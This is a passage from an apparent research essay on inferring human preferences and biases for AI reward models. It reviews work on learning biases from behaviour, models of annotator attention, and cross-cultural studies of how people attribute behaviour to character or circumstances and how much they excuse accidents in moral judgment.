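The buyer with a bias towards nuts seems ridiculous, and Armstrong thinks this reaction is useful. In *Humans interpreting humans* he argues that people have similar models of one another. Most would agree that someone who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans, and that a person who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. He attributes this to humans sharing the same mental machinery for judging others, which they also use to judge themselves. He therefore proposes that an AI system could use the normative assumption that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about that person's actual preferences and rationality.

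Collecting labels from annotators is a crude way of applying this proposal. When annotators choose between Response A and Response B, they use their ideas about people to fill in some of what the user's behaviour leaves out. This works better the more they agree, and Armstrong concedes that agreement is imperfect and varies between cultures, between individuals and within one person. His examples of drunkenness and punches are also easy ones. People could agree about those and still disagree about whether an adult who gives up a job for their parents has made a mistake. Sharing the same mental abilities would not prevent this, since people can use them to learn different things, as they do when they learn different languages.

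In section 6.2 of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann use disagreement as part of their argument. They cite Miller's 1984 finding that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, along with work by Nisbett and colleagues on cultural differences in intuitions about rationality. People within one culture also disagree. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, participants differed over the rational answer to the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Even the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any account of a person's wants and errors also contains information about the judge who produced it, including their culture, personality and history.

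If they are right, a reward model trained on such judgments could learn about its annotators as well as about users. But Miller's finding is weaker support for this than it looks, because it concerns how people explain behaviour, not whether they see it as a mistake. Armstrong goes further in *Normative assumptions*, saying that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies in human values "very differently", but he cites no evidence there.

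Using disagreement to support Conjecture 9 is in some tension with relying on agreement to find normative assumptions. Both can be right if people agree about most everyday behaviour and disagree about a smaller set of cases. Annotators' judgments would then be least reliable in the disputed cases, where behaviour and common sense also help least. Armstrong also suggests, in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, that an AI system could be told to treat a body of psychology research as roughly true. The system would then depend on the researchers' assumptions.

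### Learning biases from data

Some researchers have tried to make programs learn people's biases instead of specifying them in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) accept that this is impossible without further assumptions, and test how few are enough. They first assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then also assume either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

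They tested these ideas on twelve kinds of simulated agent moving around a small grid with rewards on some squares. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards, and half also acted with random noise. They trained a neural network to learn how the agents planned, then used it to infer which squares the agents wanted to reach. Finally, they measured how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect by acting on those inferences.

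| What the program assumed about the agents | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| They plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| They usually choose better actions, with random errors | 79.7% |
| Their wants are known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Their planning is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Only that they plan alike across tasks | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming a fixed kind of planner, but only when one of the further assumptions was added. The version without any of them was the best at predicting what the agents would do on new grids. For agents that planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, against 64% for the version that assumed near-optimal planning. The planner and wants it inferred fitted the behaviour well together, but the wants were almost useless for helping the agents. The work of Armstrong and Mindermann, and of Christiano, would lead us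 to expect this failure.

The successful versions were held back by errors in the neural network that modelled the agents' planning. When the agents planned perfectly and the researchers replaced the network with an exact model of that planning, the share of the reward rose from about 87% to 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's errors outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Better networks might fix that, but the experiment involved no people, and its assumptions would be hard to meet with real people. The researchers doubt that people have the same biases in different tasks. To use known wants, a developer would also need some cases like the refused job in which somebody had already established what the user really wanted.

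Economists often make comparable assumptions. If an analyst knows what someone wants, for example that a player wants to win the game they are serving in, the analyst can infer that person's beliefs from their choices. To infer what people want instead, many economists assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this a strong assumption. The assumption also rules out mistakes that come from false beliefs, so an economist who relied on it could not discover that the user had misjudged the job.

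An irrational person's behaviour can sometimes reveal more about what they want than a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a choice in which a rational person would avoid a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards was larger, so their behaviour does not show which one is. An optimist would risk the hole to reach the larger reward, but an observer can infer which reward is larger only if they know the person is an optimist. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning how to get what they want. If an observer assumes only that these people eventually learn to act well, the behaviour reveals their favourite action in each situation but not how they rank the others. The paper obtains a fuller ranking by assuming that people take better actions more often according to a fixed formula, but it states that this formula does not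 capture human limits.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, and the user notices every success but also mistakes half of the failures for successes. The user then sees a success rate of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%, and behaves like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70% of the time. If the rates the two users see match for every option and both start with the same beliefs, an observer who sees only their choices can do no better than guess which is which. Experiments can help when the observer has a short list of possible biases.

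Biechy and colleagues then let the observer force an option to fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with confirmation bias keeps choosing it because they discount bad news about options they already trust. The test works for this bias because the user's beliefs affect what they see, but it can fail for fixed errors of perception. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but sees every failure correctly would react to the forced failures like an unbiased user. This does not contradict Theorem 1, since the experiment can identify the user because Biechy and colleagues have already limited the possible planners to two.

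### The same problem in annotators' labels

Annotators' choices are behaviour too, so a developer who wants to know what annotators value has a similar problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates three influences on an annotator's choice between Responses A and B. Δ is how much better the annotator would find A after careful thought, β is how much attention they give to the difference, and η is any default pull towards A, such as a liking for its format. The log odds that they choose A are then η + βΔ.

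If 73% of annotators choose A, the log-odds of choosing A are about 1. A might be better by 1, with annotators giving full attention (β = 1), or better by 4, with annotators giving a quarter of that attention. Or B might be better by 1, with a default pull of 2 towards A. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate these explanations, however many labels the developer collects or however large the reward model is. The usual method assumes the first explanation and scores A one point higher. Xing's model does not include culture, but a shared habit of treating deference to parents as a mistake could act like a default pull towards A, and the reward model would count that pull as quality.

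Xing suggests collecting evidence besides the choices, such as how long each one takes. He reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but their response times carried some, because people were slower when the bars were nearly tied. Unlike the bars, the refused job has no correct answer that a developer can look up. A slow choice between A and B might mean the annotator found the responses equally good or was trying to work out what the user wanted.

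## Explaining behaviour by character or by circumstances

A shared habit of treating deference to parents as a mistake would be a reason to care where a developer hires annotators only if such habits differ between countries. The closest evidence comes from psychologists who asked people in different countries why somebody did something. The psychologists mostly sorted the answers into explanations by character (dispositional attributions) and explanations by circumstances (situational attributions).

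Psychologists had long found that people attribute others' behaviour too much to character and too little to circumstances. Many called this the "fundamental attribution error" and took it to be part of how humans perceive one another. But *Culture, attribution and automaticity* (Mason and Morris, 2010) points out that researchers had done virtually all the classic studies in individualistic English-speaking countries.

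### People, fish and murderers

Miller (1984) asked American and Indian Hindu adults and children to explain another person's behaviour. Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, a textbook figure based on the results, plots dispositional explanations as a share of all dispositional and situational ones. Americans had the higher share, and the gap between the countries was wider among adults than among children. This may be because people learn how to explain behaviour from those around them, but it could also reflect changes in India between the adults' childhoods and the children's.

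A group can score low because it rarely mentions character or because it often mentions circumstances, and the share doesn't distinguish the two. It also leaves out any explanation that fits neither heading, which may include "they misread the form".

Morris and Peng (1994) tested whether the difference extends to how people perceive events. They showed students in China and the United States animations of a blue fish swimming near a group of other fish. When the blue fish swims in front, it could be leading the others or fleeing from them. Chinese students tended to explain the fish's movements by external factors and American students by internal ones, according to *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The two groups of students did not differ when the moving objects were a circle and a rectangle, which suggests that the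 difference is limited to explanations of social events.

Morris and Peng also asked about murder. Chinese participants more often blamed stress or pressure from society, while Americans more often blamed the murderer's personality or mental illness. English-language and Chinese-language newspaper reports on the same murders differed in a similar way. The reporters weren't answering researchers' questions, so the difference probably isn't just a product of how people answer them, although reporters may write what they think their readers expect.

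### Guessing what an essay writer believes

Jones and Harris introduced a stricter test in 1967. Participants read an essay or hear a speech on a political issue, for example one supporting Fidel Castro. They learn that someone else chose the writer's side, and then estimate the writer's real opinion. Those who still conclude that the writer supports Castro show correspondence bias, which means inferring a matching attitude from behaviour that the situation explains.

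East Asians did this too. Mason and Morris cite Choi and Nisbett (1998) and Krull and colleagues (1999), who found no difference between American and East Asian participants when the writer had no choice of side. This was hard to reconcile with the view that East Asians explain behaviour by circumstances and Americans by character.

Concluding that a writer agrees with an essay they were told to write isn't always an error. Morris and Larrick (1995) found that people doubt whether an instruction alone could make someone argue well for an unpopular cause. If the essay is compelling, the writer may well have believed some of it already. So several researchers made the pressure on the writer more obvious, or the essay less revealing of the writer's views, and the results then differed between countries.

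| Study | What the researchers changed | Americans | East Asian participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Nisbett (1998) | The essay closely followed points in the experimenter's instructions | As biased as before | Koreans became less biased |
| Miyamoto and Kitayama (2002) | The essay was less compelling | As biased as before | Japanese became less biased |
| Masuda and Kitayama (2004) | The person only read out an essay that the experimenter had written | Still inferred a matching attitude | Japanese did not |

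*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a project that repeated 28 published experiments, reports the results of Miyamoto and Kitayama's first study. In that study, 58 American and 49 Japanese undergraduates read an essay for or against the death penalty and rated the writer's true attitude from 1 (against) to 15 (in favour). Americans gave the writer of the favourable essay an average rating of 10.82 and the writer of the opposing essay 3.30. The Japanese students' averages were 9.27 and 7.02.

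Psychologists often express such gaps as d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large. Here d was 2.47 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Japanese, after adjusting for how constrained each participant thought the writer had been.

These numbers are uncertain, since the statistics imply that they come from only about 30 Americans and 25 Japanese. For the Japanese, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.59, so the data were compatible with anything from no bias to a very strong one.

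### More weight on situations, not less on character

Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that dispositional thinking is widespread across cultures. In their view, East Asians infer traits and attitudes much as Americans do, but give more weight to the situation when something draws attention to it. They also thought East Asians see personality as easier to change than Americans do.

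In *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Inference*, the same three psychologists (Norenzayan, Choi and Nisbett, 2002) then tested the two kinds of inference separately. They gave 100 Korean and 97 European American students short comparisons of two people. In one, person A volunteers more hours than person B at a blood drive, and the student estimates the chance that A would also give more money than B to a homeless person. Someone who believes in a stable trait of helpfulness should give a high estimate. Overall, the Korean and American students gave equally high estimates.

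The students then rated their agreement, from 1 to 9, with three short arguments about what drives behaviour.

| Argument | Americans | Koreans |
|---|---|---|
| Personality is stable and powerful | 5.00 | 5.19 |
| Situations are more powerful than personality | 5.43 | 5.91 |
| The two interact | 7.95 | 7.79 |

Only the middle row shows a statistically reliable difference, and it is small (d is about 0.3). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random Korean student would agree with the situational argument more strongly than a random American about 58% of the time. A developer who knew only the nationalities of two annotators would do little better than chance at predicting which one favoured situational explanations more.

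In both countries, agreement with the first argument was almost unrelated to agreement with the second, so a person can believe strongly in both or in neither. Yet many attribution tasks put character at one end of a single scale and circumstances at the other, so rating one higher means rating the other lower. In the case of the refused job, a Korean annotator might think that the user is timid by nature and also that the parents left them little choice, but could not record both judgments on a single scale.

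In a second study by Norenzayan and colleagues, Koreans relied on the situation more than Americans did when predicting behaviour, but only if the description made the situation salient. The user's request mentions little besides the parents' objection, which makes the situation very salient. If the finding carries over to annotation, Korean and American annotators would be most likely to explain the user's behaviour differently on requests like this one.

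Mason and Morris report that the usual difference reverses for groups and organisations, whose behaviour East Asians are more likely than Westerners to explain by lasting internal qualities. They cite, among other studies, Friedman and colleagues (2007), who compared Chinese and American arbitrators judging broken contracts between firms. This extends the evidence beyond students to people who judge others' conduct professionally. In the example of the refused job, an annotator who followed this pattern might explain the refusal by the family's pressure, and the pressure by the family's character.

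### First impressions and later corrections

Most psychologists in this field think people explain behaviour in two steps, a quick first inference and then a slower correction that takes effort. The difference between cultures could arise in either step, and these are the two main accounts of it.

Gilbert and colleagues (1988) provided the best-known evidence for the two steps. Their participants watched a silent video of a woman fidgeting in an interview and judged how anxious a person she was. Some believed the interviewer was asking about sexual experiences, others about favourite holidays. Observers should make allowances for the embarrassing questions. Participants with attention to spare did, but those preoccupied with a coming task did so less. Apparently they had first judged her to be an anxious person and then lacked the attention to revise that judgement.

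According to the correction account, which Choi and his co-authors favoured in 1999, Americans and East Asians both start by attributing behaviour to character, but East Asians then revise that inference more thoroughly. According to the other account, East Asians often start from the situation and consider character afterwards. Mason and Morris describe an intermediate possibility, in which East Asians also start from character but have practised the correction so much that it has become effortless.

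Knowles and colleagues (2001) tried to separate these accounts by distracting people. Students in the United States and Hong Kong listened to a speech for an unpopular position, and some had to do a memory task at the same time. When the speaker had no choice of side, distracted Americans still attributed the views in the speech to the speaker, while distracted Hong Kong students made allowances for the lack of choice. Without the memory task, neither group showed much bias. If East Asians relied on effortful correction, the distracted Hong Kong students should have been as biased as the distracted Americans.

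This counts against effortful correction as the whole explanation, but it fits both of the others. Effortful correction is also hard to reconcile with the essay experiments, in which Americans with nothing to distract them were strongly biased. Better evidence for a difference in the first step comes from memory errors. After reading that Brad helped some lost tourists, Western participants often wrongly recall having seen the word "helpful". Maass and colleagues (2006) found that East Asians more readily make the opposite inference, from a trait to a particular behaviour in context.

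The first step also depends on what people are trying to find out. When Quattrone (1982) asked some participants to use an essay to learn about the situation instead of the writer, they attributed the essay to the situation. Krull (1993) found that people with this aim failed to adjust for the person's character when distracted, which is the reverse of the usual bias. So East Asians may simply be more likely to wonder about the situation unprompted, and an instruction could lead Americans to wonder about it too.

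Annotators often work fast and follow written guidelines. If the pattern Knowles and colleagues found is general, annotators from different countries would disagree most when rushed and less when given more time. If Quattrone's finding is general too, a guideline telling annotators to consider the user's circumstances could also reduce the difference. Nobody appears to have tried either change with people comparing AI outputs.

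Zou and colleagues (2009) asked students in the United States and Hong Kong what they believed about character and circumstances, and what they thought most people in their society believed. The students' answers about their society differed far more between the two places than their own beliefs did, and accounted for the differences in how they judged others. An annotator who applies the common sense of their society rather than their own beliefs might judge differently when told to think like a typical American customer.

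### What Many Labs 2 tested

Klein and colleagues included Miyamoto and Kitayama's experiment among their 28 replications. Their 7,197 participants rated the writer's support for the death penalty at 10.98 when the essay favoured it and at 4.45 when the essay opposed it. This difference gave the largest d in the project, 1.82, and the bias was statistically significant in every sample.

That is excellent evidence that correspondence bias exists in many countries. The original study's main point was a separate question, whether the strength of the bias differs between Japan and the United States. The two questions are easy to confuse. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, marks the original study as successfully replicated but quotes only the finding that participants inferred the writer's attitude from the essay.

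In an exploratory comparison between cultures, Klein and colleagues scored each country on how "WEIRD" it was (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and split the samples at the average score. Correspondence bias was almost the same size in both groups, with a d of 1.81 in the WEIRD samples and 1.84 in the others. This counts heavily against the view that the bias is peculiar to the West.

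The comparison between more and less WEIRD samples is a poor test of the narrower claim about East Asia, because the less WEIRD half includes countries such as Brazil, which Miyamoto and Kitayama do not single out. The project also varied only which side the essay took, whereas the original study varied how much the essay revealed about its writer and found a cultural difference only when it revealed little. Participants who found the essay more persuasive showed more bias, so if it seemed more persuasive in some countries than in others, that could hide or imitate a difference in attribution. Klein and colleagues avoid drawing conclusions about the original cultural differences from this comparison.

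The strength of the bias varied between samples more than chance would explain, and the WEIRD split did not account for the variation. *Data Prepping*, an informal and anonymous analysis of part of the data, compares single countries instead. The gap between the two essays differed between Americans and Japanese (p = 0.04), and between Americans and Chinese (p < 0.001). But the first comparison has 794 Americans and only 38 Japanese, and in the second the two nationalities disagreed about how persuasive the essays were. A significant result also means only that the gaps differ, not which country's is larger. Settling the matter would take a preregistered comparison with a deliberately unrevealing essay and several hundred people in each country.

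### Replications since 2020

The findings from the fish and murder studies have held up better than those from the essay studies. Cao, Carstensen and colleagues (2024), in *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*, repeated a range of cross-cultural experiments with adults. In the attribution task, participants read a crime story and explained the criminal's motives. It was one of only five tasks out of the 12 that produced robust differences in the predicted direction.

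Many of the same researchers then studied children in *Cognitive diversity in context* (Carstensen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which analysed data from 108 American and 117 Chinese children aged three to 12. The children saw stories in which two characters both jump into a pool and avoid a bicycle. An experimenter asked whether each character stayed off the bicycle because they are the kind of person who gets scared or because the bicycle is dangerous, which is the situational answer. Since both characters avoid the bicycle, the story suggests that the bicycle is the reason. American children gave fewer situational answers than Chinese children (an average count of 0.58 against 0.82, p = 0.02), and in both countries older children gave more of them than younger children.

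In this task, the evidence better supported the situational answer, and the American children missed it more often. Another result from the same children doesn't fit the usual picture of conformist China and individualist America. When offered five stickers, one in a different colour, 76% of the Chinese children chose the odd one out, compared with 61% of the Americans.

None of this establishes that culture causes the difference, because China and the United States also differ in politics, institutions and much else. In the 1990s Hong and colleagues tried to get around this problem by showing students in Hong Kong pictures of American or Chinese icons, such as Mickey Mouse or the Great Wall, and then a fish swimming in front of others. The students rated their confidence that the fish was leading on a 12-point scale, where higher numbers meant more confidence. Those who had seen the American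 pictures averaged 7.22, and those who had seen the Chinese pictures averaged 6.28. If a few pictures could switch people between two ways of explaining behaviour, the difference presumably came from learned culture.

Two groups of researchers have since repeated the experiment, with conflicting results. Wang and colleagues found the effect in 107 students in Hong Kong and then in students in mainland China, but not in older mainland adults, who had grown up before the country opened to foreign business and media. In *Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?*, Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025) report six experiments in Hong Kong with a total of 2,671 participants, including members of the general public, and found the effect in none of them. In the first experiment, the averages were 8.83 and 8.66, a negligible difference.

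The second set of results deserves more weight. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales published their plans in advance, unlike Wang and colleagues, and had 25 times as many participants in Hong Kong. Hong Kong may have changed since the 1990s, as both teams suggest, but that would not explain why two recent studies of it disagree. The failure removes one of the better arguments that culture is the cause, but it does not weaken the evidence that Chinese and American participants differ.

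### Who took part

Most of the adults in these studies were university students. Annotators are also young and educated, so this matters less here than it would for a claim about whole countries. The choice of countries is a bigger drawback, because nearly all the research compares the United States with China, Japan, Korea or Hong Kong. In Deel's figures for AI trainers, the largest groups after Americans are Indians, Filipinos, Canadians and Kenyans. The evidence on India described here is more than 40 years old, and a developer with annotators in Manila or Nairobi can learn almost nothing from studies of Japanese undergraduates.

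Variation within a country makes prediction harder still. Carstensen and colleagues cite work by Na and colleagues (2010), who gave people ten measures of how independent they felt from others and ten of how far they attended to context. Countries differ on such measures on average, but Na and colleagues found little sign that a person who scores as typically "Eastern" on one measure will also do so on another. A developer therefore couldn't expect the fish task to identify which annotators will blame the parents for the refused job.

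Language may also explain some of what researchers attribute to culture. *Probing the Cultural Constitution of Causal Cognition* notes that studies with similar findings reach very different conclusions about the mechanism. Some psychologists credit people's implicit theories of behaviour, while others point to linguistic cues, since rewording a description can shift attention from the person who acts to the thing affected. Annotators who label text in English as their second language may not behave like study participants who answered in their first language.

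Even a reliable difference in how people explain behaviour might not change how they judge it. Observers usually judge an offender less harshly if they blame circumstances for the crime. But Park, Vepachedu and colleagues (2026), in *Not That Important Why You Did It*, report that people who see themselves as closely bound to others give less weight to their causal explanations when judging blame and punishment. An annotator could explain the refused job by the parents' pressure but give that explanation little weight when choosing between Response A and Response B.

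### The answer that is usually missing

These tasks rarely give participants a way to say that the behaviour was a mistake. They can say that a fish is leading or fleeing, or that an essay writer supports or opposes the death penalty. Murders driven by mental illness and murders driven by a cruel personality both count as dispositional, although many people would say that only the cruel murderers did what they really wanted.

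Open questions allow other answers, but researchers may discard them. When Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales asked people to explain the fish in their own words, coders classed the replies as internal, contextual or invalid, using a scheme derived from Miller's. A reply that the fish had lost its way would have no category of its own. The children who heard about the bicycle could say that the character was easily scared or that the bicycle was dangerous, but not that the character had mistaken a safe bicycle for a dangerous one and would have enjoyed the ride.

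## Accidents and honest mistakes in moral judgment

Researchers who study moral judgment let participants treat behaviour as a mistake. They describe someone who causes harm by accident or because of a false belief, describe the same act done on purpose, and ask participants how bad each act was. The difference between the two ratings shows how much participants excuse the mistake.

People can recognize that an act was a mistake without excusing it. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they took a stranger's bag home from the market because it looked like their own, and asks what to write to the owner. Two annotators could agree that this was an honest mistake and still prefer different answers. One might choose a short apology because nobody is to blame, and the other an offer of compensation because the owner spent a day without their things. So when two groups differ in how harshly they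 judge accidents, the harsher group may doubt that the act was an accident, or it may accept that it was and hold the person responsible anyway.

### The wrong bag in ten societies

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) presented such stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small and traditional, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. In one story a man takes someone else's bag, either on purpose or because he mistakes it for his own. In the others he puts poison in the community's water, hits somebody or eats a forbidden food. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment and what other people would think of him.

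Across the ten societies taken together, the odds of a judgment one point harsher on a five-point scale were about five times higher when the act was intentional. Intent had the largest effect in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa. The effect also depended on the act: intent multiplied the odds by 20 for the theft of a bag, by seven for the poisoning and by only 1.5 for eating a forbidden food. Societies disagreed most about the theft. In the theft and poisoning stories, intentions mattered a great deal in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but little or not at all to the Hadza, Himba and Yasawans.

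The innocent versions of these two stories involve false beliefs, since one man thinks the bag is his and the other thinks the poison is safe. The accidental blow is a slip, because the man trips. The figures cover more than mistakes, though, because Barrett and colleagues combined the accidents with stories that left out the man's intentions and gave him a reason not to commit the act, such as seeing that the bag held nothing of value.

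They also asked about a man who hits somebody, and varied his reason. In one version, he believes he is stepping into a fight, but the two people are only playing. This false belief made judgments much milder in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but no milder on Yasawa. Barrett and Saxe (2021) write in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* that people in places like Los Angeles accepted justified mistakes as "basically completely exonerating" for hitting, poisoning and theft, while people in most of the other societies did not. The 2016 paper makes a weaker claim about hitting, since even people in Los Angeles judged the mistaken man somewhat negatively.

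Yasawans did accept some excuses. They judged the man much less harshly if he was defending himself, or if he had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. In both cases he understood the situation correctly. None of the societies excused a man who hit a weaker person in the sincere belief that it would toughen the victim up.

All these ratings measure how much people excuse an act. Barrett and colleagues also asked how intentional each act was, but only to check how people understood the stories, and they analysed those answers separately. The moral ratings alone can't show whether a Yasawan who condemned the man with the wrong bag saw his act as an honest mistake.

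### Did Yasawans see an accident?

In *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, McNamara, Willard and colleagues compared 151 Yasawans, who are iTaukei (indigenous) Fijians, with 219 Indo-Fijians, whose ancestors came from India as indentured labourers, and 561 Canadians and Americans. They added stories about failed attempts, in which someone intends harm but causes none. People who judge mainly by intentions should think a failed attempt is worse than an accident, while people who judge mainly by outcomes should think the reverse.

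The table shows how much worse each group rated the other two kinds of act than an accident, on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good).

| | Failed attempt | Successful deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|
| Yasawans | 0.20 points better | 0.29 points worse |
| Indo-Fijians | 0.85 points worse | 1.36 points worse |
| North Americans | 0.50 points worse | 0.66 points worse |

Yasawans put more weight on outcomes than the other groups did, but they still considered intentions, since they rated deliberate harm worse than accidental harm. McNamara and colleagues warn that groups may use rating scales differently. A general tendency to give low ratings could explain why Yasawans rated accidents more harshly than North Americans did, but not why Yasawans rated accidents lower than failed attempts.

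Like Yasawans, Indo-Fijians rely on close family networks and tend to understand people through their relationships, but they rated accidents 0.28 points less harshly than North Americans did. This suggests that a collectivist culture is not enough to make people unforgiving of accidents. Indo-Fijians may have been more lenient partly because they saw less harm, since they gave slightly positive ratings on average when asked how the accidents had affected the victims.

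McNamara and colleagues also asked whether the person had acted on purpose or by accident. For the accidents, the average Yasawan answer was almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, while the other two groups' averages were more than a point closer to "by accident". The stories stated what the person knew or wanted, so Yasawans did not have to guess. Some of their harshness may therefore come from doubting that the act was an accident. McNamara and colleagues suggest that some Fijians are reluctant to believe in pure accidents, and mention local beliefs about sorcery, in which illness and death result from other people's hidden intentions.

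In other cases, people recognize that harm was accidental and still don't excuse it. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review experiments in which participants judge harm while a second task takes up their attention. These participants can still tell accidental harm from deliberate harm, but they judge accidents more harshly than people who can concentrate. Observers are also more likely to conclude that a person was careless when an accident does severe damage, even if the person behaved exactly like someone whose accident did little damage.

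A developer who asked annotators only how blameworthy a user was could not tell whether they believed the user took the bag by accident. An annotator who doubted this might change their mind if the user explained what happened, but one who already believed it would not need the explanation.

### When people avoid talking about other minds

Yasawans follow what anthropologists call norms of mental opacity, which are common in parts of the Pacific. People in such communities say that nobody can know what someone else is thinking, and often consider it improper to speculate about it aloud. In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues describe how Bosavi adults in Papua New Guinea correct children who mention another person's feelings, redirecting them to what anyone can see, such as crying instead of sadness. The children would not need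 correcting if they had not already started to infer what others feel.

The anthropologist Alan Rumsey found that in legal disputes the Ku Waru, also in Papua New Guinea, almost never said what another person had been thinking. They argued that only God could know someone's reasons. Yet Ku Waru parents and young children talked about lying and deceit much more than comparable North American families did. Barrett and Saxe accept Rumsey's interpretation that people invoke the norm against saying what others think to remind one another that a stated intention may be false. Someone who worries about being deceived is already thinking about what others know and want.

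McNamara and colleagues tested whether Yasawans would give intentions more weight if something drew their attention to thoughts. Before each story, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would want or not want from them. In some sessions, Yasawans did the same for their ancestor spirits. Yasawans who had listed thoughts rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse than those who had listed actions, and almost one point more deserving of punishment. The lists made no significant difference to the Canadians' ratings.

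The experiment shows that Yasawans can use information about intentions, but not that they can infer intentions, because the stories supplied that information. Thinking about thoughts made Yasawans condemn bad intentions more, but had no significant effect on how they judged accidents.

Curtin and colleagues argue that the result counts against the idea that Yasawans privately consider intentions but leave them out of their answers, because a reminder should then have changed nothing. But a researcher who asks about thoughts may also suggest that thoughts are an acceptable topic, so the reminder could change what people are willing to say without changing what they notice. A similar problem could arise if a developer asked annotators to write down why a user acted as they did. An annotator who thinks it rude to guess might leave the box empty despite having a clear view of the user's motives.

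### Close kin and costly accidents

Curtin and colleagues reanalysed the data to find out why the ten societies differed. They scored each society on kinship intensity, using features such as clans, cousin marriage, shared land and extended-family households. They predicted that people would excuse mistakes less where kinship was more intensive.

One of several proposed reasons for judging an act by its outcome rather than its intent concerns disputes between families. Suppose a man from one clan kills a man from another. Both clans can agree that he did it, but his own clan insists it was an accident and the victim's clan is sure it was murder. If everyone belongs to one side or the other, nobody impartial can settle the question. A rule that fixes the penalty by the outcome avoids the argument.

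The data fit the prediction for theft, physical harm and poisoning, but not clearly for forbidden food. For physical harm, people in all the societies judged deliberate blows about equally harshly, but accidental ones more harshly where kinship was more intensive. The pattern was almost unchanged when Curtin and colleagues left out Los Angeles, the only city.

Ten societies are still very few for a claim about what makes societies differ, and the effect of intent only loosely follows the intensity of kinship. Intent shifted judgments by 1.35 standard deviations in Los Angeles and by only 0.08 on Yasawa. But the shift was 0.85 among the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, whose kinship is among the most intensive in the sample. Barrett and colleagues found no significant effect of intent among the Himba, whose kinship is less intensive than the Sursurunga's. Curtin and colleagues acknowledge that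 the link is a correlation, and they registered their hypothesis after some preliminary analysis of the data.

They also searched ethnographies of 146 societies for strict liability, which means holding people responsible for harm whether or not they intended it. The ethnographies had enough information on only 38 societies, 16 of which clearly had such rules. Three quarters of the cases involved a death, so the cases provide little evidence about smaller harms.

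### Fault, harm and repair

Strict liability is a rule about who pays for harm, though it can look like a refusal to recognise mistakes. One of the ethnographies describes two men among the Eastern Toraja of Indonesia who spent a night fishing for eels. One mistook the other's leg for an eel and cut it, and the man bled to death. The community recognised the mistake but still required the survivor to pay two buffaloes. In such cases the victim's relatives might demand the killer's life, but the ethnographers knew of no case in which anyone had accepted this demand.

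*The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) separates fault from consequences in Madagascar, where both anthropologists had done long fieldwork. Many Malagasy people believe incest brings disaster on whole communities, including failed crops and the deaths of children, even if the couple did not know they were related. Astuti and Bloch told two people a story about siblings who are separated at birth, meet as adults and have sex. Both said the siblings were not at fault because they didn't know, but that terrible misfortune would follow anyway. An observer who recorded only the expected misfortune might wrongly conclude that ignorance was no excuse.

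The same communities distinguish clearly between accidents and deliberate acts in everyday life. Someone who breaks a neighbour's bucket has to replace it whether or not they meant to break it. After an accident, they apologise and offer to replace it, but if they kicked it over on purpose, there will be a fight and a complaint to the village assembly, which may order further compensation. In another study, 15 adults heard about an abandoned baby raised by strangers who knew nothing of his birth family's food taboos. Four in five thought that breaking those taboos would not harm him, because he didn't know about them. The conversations about siblings and buckets involved only a few people, so they are better evidence that the distinction exists than of how common it is.

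An annotator could make the same distinctions when choosing a reply for the user with the wrong bag. They could prefer the reply that offers compensation without blaming the user, let alone doubting the user's story.

### Context or culture?

Barrett and Saxe use the Malagasy evidence in a wider argument that people everywhere consider intentions in some situations and ignore them in others, often similar ones. Americans, for instance, tend to disregard intentions when someone breaks a speed limit, but not when someone drives recklessly. Barrett and Saxe accept that cultures differ in how they treat mistakes, but deny that some cultures simply care less about what people were thinking.

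Barrett and Saxe base part of their case on the data from the ten societies. In the statistical model that Barrett and colleagues used, the variance between societies was 0.26 for the overall effect of intent and 0.64 for severity towards each kind of act. Barrett and Saxe describe the second figure as about twice the first, and conclude that variation between contexts within societies is much greater than the average difference between societies in the effect of intentions.

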